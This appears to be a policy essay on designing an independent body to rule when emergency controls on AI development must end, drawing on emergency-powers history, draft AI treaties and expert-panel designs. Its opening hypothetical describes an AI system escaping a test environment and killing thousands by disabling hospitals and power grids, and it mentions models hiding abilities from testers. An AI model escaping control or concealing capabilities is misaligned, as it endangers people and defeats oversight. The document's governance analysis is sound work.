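# Designing an independent body to rule on when emergency control of AI should end

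## Why the holder of emergency power should not decide when it ends

Many constitutions give governments emergency powers, which they may use only during an acute danger, such as a war or a rebellion, and must give up afterwards. In the past few years, researchers and some governments have begun to discuss something similar for artificial intelligence. If an advanced AI system caused a disaster, or looked likely to, states might restrict the development of such systems to a very small group until the danger had passed, and someone would have to decide when it had. People who work on AI have very little precedent for designing an independent body to make that decision, unlike constitutional lawyers, who have a long record to draw on.

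In a hypothetical case, an AI system escapes a company's test environment and, over nine days, shuts down hospitals, power stations and payment networks in several countries. Thousands of people die. Fifteen governments form a coalition and ban the training of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability yet reached) everywhere except in one project. The coalition runs that project to build defences against a repeat. Under the founding agreement, the ban lasts as long as the danger does.

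Three years later the project's directors report that the danger persists. Their evidence is tests on the project's own models, and they keep the results secret because publishing them would help anyone who wanted to repeat the disaster. The project now employs most of the leading researchers, and the fifteen governments rely on its models for their own defence. The directors may well be right, but nobody outside the project can check, and few people would lose more than the directors if the ban ended.

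The ban and the project's monopoly are *emergency controls*, temporary measures that restrict advanced AI development, or the right to permit it, to a few actors because of an acute danger. The *holder* is the government, company, project or coalition that exercises these controls. In the invented case, it is the coalition, acting through its project. A *ruling body* would be an independent institution that decides whether the controls must end, and an *ending ruling* is its decision that all or a stated part of them must. The body could err by lifting the controls while the danger persists (a *wrongful ending*) or by keeping them after the danger has passed (a *wrongful continuation*).

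The holder has more to fear from ending emergency control too early than from continuing it too long. If control ends too early, a second disaster may follow, and the holder would be responsible for the decision that allowed it. The harm from continuing too long is harder to trace to a single event, because it consists of companies that nobody founds, research that nobody does, and power that becomes more entrenched each year. Even scrupulous directors therefore have a reason to err towards continuing, and directors who enjoy their position also have a personal interest in keeping it.

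Wrongly extending emergency control of AI could have unusually serious consequences. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author presents as work in progress, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the mental work that people do) might become a de facto world government. If its systems improved themselves fast enough, the project could outgrow every rival, and would then hand power back only if it chose to. The note favours an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, as governments did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. Such an agreement requires the parties to renegotiate, but it does not settle who decides if they disagree about the danger. A body set up to decide would be worth having only while other states could still make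 the holder obey, which they could not do if the project had outgrown them all.

### The rule against judging one's own cause

The invented case breaks an old legal maxim, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that no one should be judge in their own cause. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the maxim to the emperor Justinian's law code and, in English law, to Bonham's Case of 1610. In that case, a chartered college of physicians had claimed the authority to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and Chief Justice Coke objected that the college's censors were acting as judges, ministers and parties at once. James Madison later applied the idea to legislatures, arguing in *Federalist* No. 10 that a group with an interest in a law is at least as unfit to judge it as a single person would be.

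Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives two reasons for the maxim that no one should judge their own case, and both apply to emergency controls. The first is accuracy. People can be presumed to act for their own benefit, so a judge with a stake in the case will tend to get the answer wrong. The second is fairness, which matters even if the judge is excellent. If one party may judge the case, the other party has the same claim to judge it. If the project's directors were entitled to rule on the ban, it would be hard to say why the companies under the ban were not, and nobody would trust those companies to rule on it.

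### Rome, Rossiter and the separation of roles

The best-known attempt to apply this thinking to emergencies is the Roman dictatorship. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), by the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, starts from it to study crisis government in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. In ordinary times two consuls led the Roman Republic for a year, and each could veto the other. This arrangement was poorly suited to fighting a desperate war, so when the Senate judged the Republic to be in grave danger, it could propose appointing a dictator. One of the consuls then named someone other than himself, usually a private citizen of high reputation. The dictator received almost unlimited authority for at most six months, and convention obliged him to resign as soon as he had finished the task.

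The Senate controlled the dictator's money. If he stayed on after the emergency had clearly ended, the tribunes, who were the magistrates of the common people, could force him out, and he risked prosecution afterwards. In 363 BC the Romans appointed Lucius Manlius Imperiosus dictator to drive in a ritual nail and so appease the gods during a plague. He acted as if he had been appointed as a general, and had to resign when all the tribunes opposed him. Rossiter estimated that there were about ninety dictatorships in three hundred years, some fifty of them for war, and found no dictator who overstayed the time limit.

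Lazar's *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) calls the Roman dictatorship a favourite of writers on emergency government, much cited and poorly understood. According to van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, informal pressure restrained the dictators, rather than formal law. Machiavelli similarly wrote that a dictator's greatest glory lay in giving up the office promptly. The later history fits this reading. Schmitt's *Dictatorship* (1926) recounts that the Romans appointed no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. A special law then gave Sulla the office for an indefinite period, and Caesar took it in 46 BC. The title had survived without the restraint that once came with it. This is discouraging for anyone drafting an AI agreement, because a six-month limit is much easier to copy than the shame of breaking it.

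The Roman limit was also six months because early Romans fought only in summer. It matched the length of a campaign, so they mostly didn't have to judge whether the danger was over. The danger from an AI model doesn't follow a season. Rossiter thought the fixed Roman term "not quite valid for the twentieth century", though he wanted some time limit on every grant of emergency power.

Rossiter drew eleven criteria for emergency rule from these histories. Under two of them, those who will wield the emergency powers should never be the ones to decide whether to begin or end emergency rule. In practice, he wrote, executives usually ask for more power than they need, a state of emergency is far easier to declare than to end, and every constitutional government that had used such powers came out with a permanently stronger state. Abraham Lincoln in effect appointed himself to wield emergency powers,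 and Rossiter thought he had no alternative. An American president could bring most of his emergency powers into force by proclaiming an emergency on his own authority. The French state of siege came closest to the ideal, at least on paper, since the legislature declared it and the executive used the powers.

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004), a typology of emergency powers, also separates the authority that declares an emergency from the one that then uses the powers. In the invented AI case the two were never separate, because the coalition that declared the emergency also runs the project. Even if a neutral body had declared it, ending the controls would need its own check. A legislature that was impartial when it voted for the controls may, three years later, depend on the project for its country's defence.

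It also matters who can remove the body that checks emergency power. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president take whatever measures public safety required, but he had to revoke them if the Reichstag, the parliament, demanded it. This met Rossiter's criterion on paper, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. William Quirk, in his introduction to a later edition of Rossiter's book, calls this the drafters' fatal mistake, but adds that the republic did not fall because of a drafting error.

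After martial law under Ferdinand Marcos, the drafters of the Philippine constitution were more careful. As the Supreme Court of the Philippines sets out in *G.R. No. 171396* (2006), a president may impose martial law for no more than sixty days and must report to Congress within forty-eight hours. Congress can revoke martial law by a majority of all its members, which the president cannot override, and only Congress can extend it. Any citizen may also ask the court to review whether the facts justified martial law, and the court must decide within thirty days.

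The same judgment covers the takeover of private businesses in a national emergency, a power much closer to an AI ban. Marcos used it in 1972 against electricity, telephone and airline companies. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that a president may declare the emergency alone but, without a law from Congress, cannot decide whether circumstances warrant a takeover or when those circumstances have ended. The ruling makes Rossiter's criterion binding law in the Philippines for this one power.

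### Vermeule's objection

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the maxim that no one should judge their own cause is a half-truth. Public law allows it in many places, often for good reason. American legislators set their own pay, and federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' salaries. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld a state medical board that investigated doctors, brought the charges and then decided them, which is close to the arrangement that Coke had condemned in Bonham's Case. Vermeule argues that anyone who objects to an institution judging itself must also ask whether the conflict can be avoided and, if so, what would be lost by avoiding it.

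The drawback he documents most fully is the loss of expertise. The people with a stake in a decision usually know the most about it, and some of what they know comes from experience and is hard to pass on. This is the best argument for leaving the decision with the project. Even the Supreme Court of the Philippines accepted a version of it. On the milder step of calling out the armed forces, the court deferred to the president because her intelligence network put her in the best position to know the state of the country. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand", according to an opinion piece in IPS Journal. But expertise can be partly separated from the power to decide. The project's scientists can hand over their test results, explain them and answer hostile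 questions without having a vote. A lot of knowledge could still be lost in the process, depending on the ruling body's access and its own technical staff.

The need for speed is a reason to let the holder impose controls quickly, or reimpose them if a new threat appears, but it is a weaker reason to let the holder decide when they end. Vermeule cites Alexander Hamilton's argument that the president should have the power to pardon rebels because a well-timed offer may end a rebellion, and losing "a week, a day, an hour" while the legislature assembles may be fatal. After three years of a ban, a month of hearings on whether to lift it would do comparatively little harm.

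A disinterested ruling body may also lack the motivation to act, which the American founders called energy. If its members neither gain nor lose from the controls, they might leave the question undecided for years, and the holder would keep its power in the meantime. The remedy is to let interested parties, who have that motivation, start the process without letting them decide it. Companies under the ban, or states outside the coalition, could have a right to demand a ruling, much as any Philippine citizen can challenge martial law in court.

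Vermeule also warns that a rule against self-judging can give one institution power over another. The delegates who wrote the US constitution let members of Congress set their own pay partly because they feared that whoever paid the members would control them. A ruling body could similarly abuse its position by threatening to rule that emergency control should end unless the project changed its research. It would have less room to do this if it could rule only on a narrow question about the danger.

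His deeper argument is that in some settings every arrangement leaves somebody judging their own cause. He borrows it from Justice Joseph Story and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Story wrote in 1816 that the final right of decision must rest somewhere and that people can abuse it wherever it rests. Waldron points out that unless appeals go on forever, some person or institution has the last word, and so rules on the acceptability of its own view. If a second panel reviewed the ruling body, the same problem would arise with that panel.

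This seems right about finality, but it shows much less about self-interest. When the project's directors rule on the ban, they decide whether to keep a monopoly, a budget and possibly more power than any government has had. An outsider on a fixed salary decides whether her own reading of the evidence should prevail. Both have the last word, but only the directors stand to gain money and power from their ruling. The gap would narrow if the ruling body existed only for as long as the emergency did, because its members would then abolish their own jobs by ending it. Paying them for a fixed term, whatever they decide, would remove most of that problem. The regress is harder to deal with when it returns in disputes over the limits of the ruling body's own authority. If the coalition replaced the ban with a licensing scheme under which only its own project ever got a licence, someone would have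 to decide whether that still counted as an emergency control.

The strongest objection to a real ruling body may be one Vermeule makes about politics. The people an independent body is supposed to restrain are often the people who create it, and they can rig its membership or undo its independence later. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of the state's independent commission on electoral districts, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party. American presidents typically control policy at supposedly independent agencies by the end of their first term, partly by appointing people whose views they can predict. If the fifteen governments chose the ruling body's members after the disaster, they would probably control it in similar ways. Choosing the members beforehand would be better, because no government would yet know whether it would be in the coalition.

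Vermeule often prefers to leave the decision where it is and add other safeguards. Madison did this with the expulsion of members of Congress, where each chamber judges its own members but needs two thirds of the votes. A coalition could keep the decision but require a large majority for each renewal of the ban, perhaps one that rises over time, as in a scheme by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. This would be easier to set up than a new institution. It would protect the coalition's minority against its majority, but would do little for anyone outside the coalition when all fifteen members profit from the ban.

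### The situation in October 2026

As of mid-October 2026, there are no emergency controls on AI and no institution has the task of deciding when such controls must end, although researchers have drafted international agreements that touch on the question. Governments and companies have agreed to much looser arrangements. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House with no formal enforcement mechanism. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such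 talks can do a good deal of good, but neither government has given anyone the authority to rule against it.

In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body rather than voluntary promises alone. The body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents (news agency Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from external networks at first, under independent oversight. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

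Finland, Norway and more than twenty other countries have proposed an international agency for frontier AI, along with common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations. According to IPS Journal, the agency would also coordinate a collective response when AI systems cross dangerous capability thresholds. That would make it an obvious candidate to hold the power to impose emergency controls. If it also decided when the thresholds no longer mattered, it would be judging its own case, even with many countries on its board. A UN scientific panel on AI already exists, but it could only supply evidence.

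The same article argues that governments can build institutions quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency, set up in the wake of the oil shocks of the 1970s. This is reassuring for an agency that responds to a crisis, but if a ruling body were set up in such a hurry, the new holders of emergency power would be its founders.

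## What the body is asked, and what happens if it does not answer

Founders can decide much of a ruling body's work in advance by choosing the question it answers. In the invented case, the fifteen governments could ask it whether the danger of another disaster has passed. They could instead write a list of conditions and ask whether those conditions hold. Or they could give the ban an expiry date and ask, shortly before then, whether to extend the ban.

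If the body has to say whether the danger has passed, its members must first decide what the danger was. It could be the system that escaped, any system able to do the same, or advanced AI in general. They must also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that governments may want to limit AI for different reasons. One may worry about AI systems acting on their own, another about engineered pandemics and another about unemployment. A question this open lets the body respond to developments that nobody foresaw, but a government that loses can always complain, perhaps rightly, that the members ruled according to their politics.

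A list of conditions takes most of this discretion away from the members and gives it to whoever writes the list. One of Finke's example conditions is met if motivated testers, given a fixed time, cannot get harmful output from a model above a set level of capability. Even a body with few experts could check the result, though a pass might be weak evidence that the model is safe. In the research Finke draws on, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none beat it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened it to a public challenge, several people beat it within five days. Finke thinks there is generally a trade-off between a condition's accuracy and its verifiability.

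Conditions can also be manipulated. Companies that want the ban lifted will work to meet the conditions as worded rather than as intended. If the condition is a period without serious AI incidents, anyone who wants the ban to continue can cause an incident. If a particular country must join a joint AI project before the ban ends, that country can prolong the ban by staying out.

A body that rules on extension can weigh everything, including the ban's drawbacks. It might find that the danger persists and still let the ban expire because the ban does more harm than good. A body that rules only on the danger could not do this. The founders keep control of the timing, and the holder of emergency control has to argue for more time instead of waiting for others to argue for ending it. The Philippine Congress has this job when a president wants martial law to run beyond sixty days. Deciding whether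 to extend is an openly political judgement, which is harder to entrust to unelected specialists than a finding of fact.

Founders can combine these approaches. An expiry date guarantees that the question comes up, and written conditions leave less room for an arbitrary answer.

### How treaties and drafted AI agreements end

Existing treaties offer little to copy. Finke surveyed eight treaty regimes on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum term of about fourteen years, and any signatory could end it for everybody with two years' notice, as Japan eventually did. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of twenty-five years. In 1995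 its members extended it indefinitely, so they will not have to decide on extension again.

If a treaty has no clause on ending it, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end it only if all of them consent. Drafters who leave out such a clause therefore keep the treaty in force by default and give every party a veto over ending it.

Finke's own proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone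 Layer, whose members committed to research and agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, applying the restrictions first and setting the conditions for relaxing them later.

There is a good reason to wait, since nobody yet knows what adequate preparation for advanced AI would look like, and a few years under the limit would show how safety research fares. Finke gives governments the final decision on the conditions because he expects some to worry more about AI than others, and he doesn't want the organisation to impose conditions that are too lax or too strict. But after five years the governments would know who was profiting from the limit, which they could not have known at the start. The organisation would also have a conflict of interest, though a smaller one, because it would both draft the conditions and determine whether they are met.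 The proposal has no further step if the governments still disagree after the two extra years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further and drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and last indefinitely. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and experts agreed that the methods work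 for superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored AI project would also have to be in place.

These conditions are tentative, and Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. The conditions appear in the paper's explanation of the treaty, which doesn't assign anyone to judge whether they have been met. In practice the decision would fall to an executive council. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could change the treaty only by consensus. The council would hold a review conference every three years, but other countries could only recommend amendments.

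The same draft is much more careful about ending smaller powers. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of its technical body may change the computing limits at once, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. A country that sabotages or bombs another's AI project must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once those conditions are met, but the draft makes no such commitment for the ban, which affects far more people.

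Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), another work-in-progress note, sketches an interim treaty for a joint project that would control frontier training among its members. The members must replace it with a definitive treaty within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. "If necessary", an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived.

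The committee's finding would therefore determine when the interim arrangement had to end. If it found that AGI had arrived in 2031, the arrangement would have to end by 2036. If its members could not agree, the arrangement could run until 2045. The question is technical, but up to nine more years of control would depend on the answer, and the project would have a strong incentive to argue that its systems still fell short in some line of work. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the deadline passes without a definitive arrangement, so the project would presumably carry on.

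An earlier draft gives the decision to the people with most at stake in it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium at the same 10²⁴ operations, with a conference at least once a year to review the limit. An international agency would enforce the treaty and research how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium if there was "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency's researchers would be judging their own work, and a favorable judgment would give them permission to build superintelligence. The treaty only obliges governments to negotiate about creating the agency, so if the talks failed, the agency that was supposed to lift the moratorium would not exist.

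The best-known conditions come from a much shorter text. In October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The full statement, in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

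The statement's wording matters because others may copy it into laws, although it would be unfair to expect one sentence to name a judge or explain how to measure public support. "Not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for ending the ban, but not sufficient. A government could accept that scientists and the public were both satisfied and still keep the ban. Miotti's draft has the same gap because it only permits the agency to lift the moratorium. A list of conditions restrains whoever holds the emergency powers only if the controls must end once the conditions are met.

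### Requests, partial endings and reversals

The right to ask for a ruling matters almost as much as the question the body must answer. Under the MIRI draft, a country that thought the danger had passed could submit a recommendation, but the council would not have to adopt it. Companies could not submit one. A right to demand a ruling, like the one Philippine citizens have over martial law, would be more useful than repeated review conferences.

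Applicants could abuse an unlimited right to request rulings. A company might file a new request every month until the members gave in, and each hearing would expose more secret test results to more people. A review every three years, as in the MIRI draft, seems too slow when models change so much in a single year. A reasonable compromise would be one scheduled ruling a year, with an extra one if an applicant produces substantial new evidence. Each request also needs a deadline for the answer, because otherwise nobody could show that the members had failed to decide.

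The body can relax or end some controls while keeping others. Finke imagines governments raising the computing limit in steps, and distinguishes a condition for relaxing the controls from one that ends them for good. Small steps help because each one yields evidence about the next. In the invented case, the body could let outside companies train somewhat larger models under inspection, or open the coalition's project to researchers from other countries. But the holder could exploit this by offering one minor relaxation after another while keeping its monopoly. Applicants should therefore be able to challenge a particular control, including the monopoly, so that the holder cannot choose which one to give up.

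A fixed computing limit may also weaken on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, developers who stayed within an unchanged limit could, after five years, build models that would have needed more than 200 times as much computation at the start. This is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research. A body that left the limit alone for five years would in effect have allowed a large part of the control to end, perhaps without realizing it.

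A ruling that ends emergency control is harder to reverse than to make. The body can forbid new training runs again, but it cannot undo the runs that companies have finished in the meantime. Scher and colleagues argue that if a pause comes after someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which takes more invasive measures. If the developer has published the model, governments may not be able to control it at all. A cautious ruling would therefore allow monitored training first and the publication of models last.

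### The reverse veto on Iraq

If the members still fail to reach a decision by the deadline, the *default rule* determines whether the controls lapse or continue. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s show how much can depend on this rule.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it. *Resolution 687* (1991) then set the terms of the ceasefire and of the sanctions. The ban on buying Iraqi goods would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council set no such conditions for ending the ban on selling goods to Iraq. It would review that ban every sixty days "in the light of the policies and practices" of the Iraqi government, a test so vague that it could cover almost anything. The arms embargo would stay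 until the Council decided otherwise, and none of these measures had an end date.

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a decision. A veto normally stops the Council from doing something new, but lifting the sanctions on Iraq required a decision, so a single permanent member could keep them in place for as long as it liked. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. Twelve of the Council's fifteen members had voted for Resolution 687, but even fourteen could not have ended the sanctions if a permanent member objected.

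The vague conditions made matters worse. Each permanent member could decide for itself what the resolution's goals were and whether Iraq had achieved them, as the Middle East research group MERIP (1995) explained. From late 1993 Iraq pressed for a full lifting of sanctions, with encouragement from France and Russia, but the Council lifted the general trade sanctions only in 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the Iraqi government.

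Regular reviews did not solve this problem, because the sanctions continued if a review ended in disagreement. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 689* (1991) stated the same rule openly for the observer mission on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. Only a further decision of the Council could end the mission, and the Council would review it every six months. A defender of the rule could say it worked as intended, since an impatient majority could not lift the sanctions on Iraq early. But it also let one government block all the others, for reasons that might have nothing to do with the original danger.

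### One deadlock under three default rules

Suppose the coalition in the invented case does have a ruling body, which must rule on the ban by the end of the third year. The project's directors report that the danger persists and give the body a summary of their tests, but they refuse to hand over the full results. Half the members accept the summary, half do not, and the deadline passes without a ruling.

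If the default is lapse, the ban ends that night. Other companies may start training at once, because they will have seen the date coming. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend its last months preparing, and he notes that the fastest builder of a frontier data centre so far needed only about four months. If the directors were right about the danger, a second disaster could follow before anyone restored the ban. But the directors would have known for three years that a deadlock would end their monopoly, so they would have had a strong reason to show the members the full results. The other companies would have had the opposite incentive, because they could end the ban by persuading enough members to block an extension, without convincing anyone that the danger had passed.

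If the default is continuation, nothing changes that night or, probably, the next year. The directors have learned that a summary is enough. They have no reason to share more, since better evidence could only hurt them, and they need just enough friendly members to prevent a majority. Governments outside the coalition would look for other ways out. Finke thinks that states are more likely to break an agreement if it leaves them too little control over their own affairs, and most treaties allow withdrawal for this reason. His proposal would allow it at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, and Miotti's at six. The MIRI draft requires twelve months and would keep controls on a state even after it left. The state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and the others could attack it if it then tried to build superintelligence.

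The founders could also have a deadlock extend the ban automatically once, perhaps for a year, after which it would expire unless the body voted to keep it. In Finke's version, governments would have to agree to the extra two years, so a deadlock among them would presumably end the agreement at once. An automatic extension keeps the ban from ending suddenly before anyone is ready, and members who doubted the summary could use the time to demand the evidence they lacked. But the directors would gain an extra year by refusing to cooperate. To limit this, the founders could make the extension depend on the directors handing over the full results by a fixed date.

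Even then, the year might run out with the danger real and the members still divided. The coalition would need a way to reimpose the ban if new evidence appeared, or a single deadlock could leave everyone exposed. But if the coalition could do this on its own authority, it could declare a new emergency as soon as each ban lapsed. Someone outside the coalition would have to approve the new ban within days.

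Scher and colleagues have a serious argument for continuation. They think alignment is probably very hard, that five years might not be enough, and that governments should prepare for a long halt that later leaders could shorten. If ending too early could mean extinction, a rule that lets controls lapse because a committee could not agree looks reckless. But their treaty would stop the United States and China from training advanced models too. Both countries would give something up each year the ban lasted, so they would have some reason to end it when they safely could. The coalition in the invented case has much less reason, because its own project is exempt.

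The founders could therefore set different defaults for the ban and the exemption. After a deadlock and one extension, the project's exemption would lapse, and the ban on training would continue for everyone, including the project. The directors would no longer benefit from a divided body, and would have to produce their evidence or stop training. This would also interrupt the project's work on defences, which would be harmful if the danger persisted. The founders could exempt that work, as long as outsiders were allowed to inspect it.

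## Panels of experts

If the project's directors do hand over their full test results, the ruling body will still have to judge whether the tests would have caught the system that escaped, whether a model might be hiding some of its abilities, and how well the new defences would hold up. Politicians or ordinary citizens would have to take someone else's word for the answers, most likely the directors', which is a good reason to fill the body with experts who can check the answers themselves.

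Finke considers a council of AI safety experts, which the governments behind his limit on computing power would appoint. The council would meet regularly, and the limit could rise only with its approval. Governments might ask it how likely unrestricted AI development is to cause human extinction over the next twenty-five years, and how much the limit lowers that likelihood. If the limit makes little difference, it can go. (Finke's paper has this rule the wrong way round, and would end the agreement if it did lower the risk substantially, which must be a slip.)

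Governments fear different risks and may be more or less cautious than the council, so some might reject its verdict. A government worried mainly about mass unemployment would not be very reassured to hear that extinction is unlikely. Governments that foresee such disagreements would regard the council as a limit on their sovereignty, and Finke expects them to be less willing to sign.

Better science would not settle disagreements about how much risk to accept. Suppose all the experts agree that lifting the ban would raise the chance of a second disaster in the next ten years from 1% to 3%. A country that lost thousands of people in the first disaster might find the increase intolerable, while a poorer country that hopes for cheap medicines designed by AI might gladly accept it. An expert on neural networks knows no better than anyone else which country is right. If the panel decides anyway,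 its members impose their own attitude to risk, perhaps without noticing.

Experts would not currently agree on the numbers either. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and how to address them, but he thinks a survey now would produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. A panel's forecast would therefore depend heavily on who sat on it.

Finke's alternative is to give the council narrower problems, like the open problems in mathematics that carry a prize. One candidate is to find a method for proving that an AI system meets written safety requirements, by extracting the algorithms that a neural network has learned and checking them mathematically. Experts could judge with some authority whether anyone had done this. But many developers regard provable safety as unattainable, as Finke notes, and a ban that ended only with such a proof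 might never end. Somebody would also have to write the safety requirements, which again raises the question of how much harm to tolerate.

### A technical board with binding powers

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that experts decide rather than advise. She imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve each training run at a new scale and each important new use of a model inside the project. The project would have to wait until its teams presented a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. Any member of the technical staff who saw signs of danger could halt a training run at once, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

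Like a ruling body, the board decides when a stop should end, but it supervises only the project. It has no say over whether outside companies may resume training, and Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately keeps it out of strategy and diplomacy. In the invented case, such a board could stop the project from using its exemption but could not end the ban for anyone else.

If founders extended the board's powers to the ban, they would have to reconsider the burden of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the project prove that each step is safe, which restrains the holder. Requiring the same proof from companies under the ban would protect the holder's monopoly, because perhaps no company could provide it. She thinks watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible to produce before training. It would be fairer to hold the project and the companies to one standard, so that the board could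 not approve a training run for the project and refuse a competitor a similar run under similar safeguards.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety, as far as possible, though she admits that the boundary isn't sharp. Her own design goes beyond technical safety, because the board would also set the acceptable level of risk. She cites nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes designers show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that limit, but they can't calculate whether the limit should be 10,000 years rather than 1,000 or 100,000.

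Hastings-Woodhouse also draws on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals. It distinguished risk assessment, which describes a danger as accurately as possible, from risk management, which involves value judgements about what to do. If officials blur the two, their preferences can distort the risk estimates, and outsiders will trust the estimates less. The report stopped short of recommending separate staff, because the two groups might then communicate badly. She thinks the stakes justify a separate team for the estimates. For a ruling on ending emergency control, the body's founders could go further and have governments set the tolerable level of risk in advance, so that the experts would only have to say whether the actual risk exceeded it.

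American experience with such boards is mixed. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy and on using the atomic bomb against Japan. The physicists were not full members, and scientists who disagreed with them could only write reports and petitions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency, has up to five members, who by law must be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy must give the board access to its weapons facilities and respond to the board's recommendations, but it may reject them. The five heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make binding rules, but the law that set up their posts requires no particular qualification.

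### The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft dropped

At least on paper, one expert panel's verdict on AI had large consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology that would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract later became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 agreement reportedly used a very different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

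Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). This was a conflict of interest, because declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft could have sued if it thought a declaration was in bad faith, but the case might have taken years. Some Microsoft executives had considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, Futurism reported.

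On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Under the terms listed in OpenAI (2025), their revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel found. The fixed dates were sensible because they limited how much either company could lose if the panel never reached a decision. But only OpenAI could start the process, because the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI.

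The companies published almost nothing about how the panel would work. The news report *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that they did not disclose who would sit on it or how they would choose the members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* said there were no public criteria and no clear definition. The 2019 definition is now known, but it is unclear whether the panel would have applied it, the reported profit test or something else. One of these tests might call for economists and another for computer scientists.

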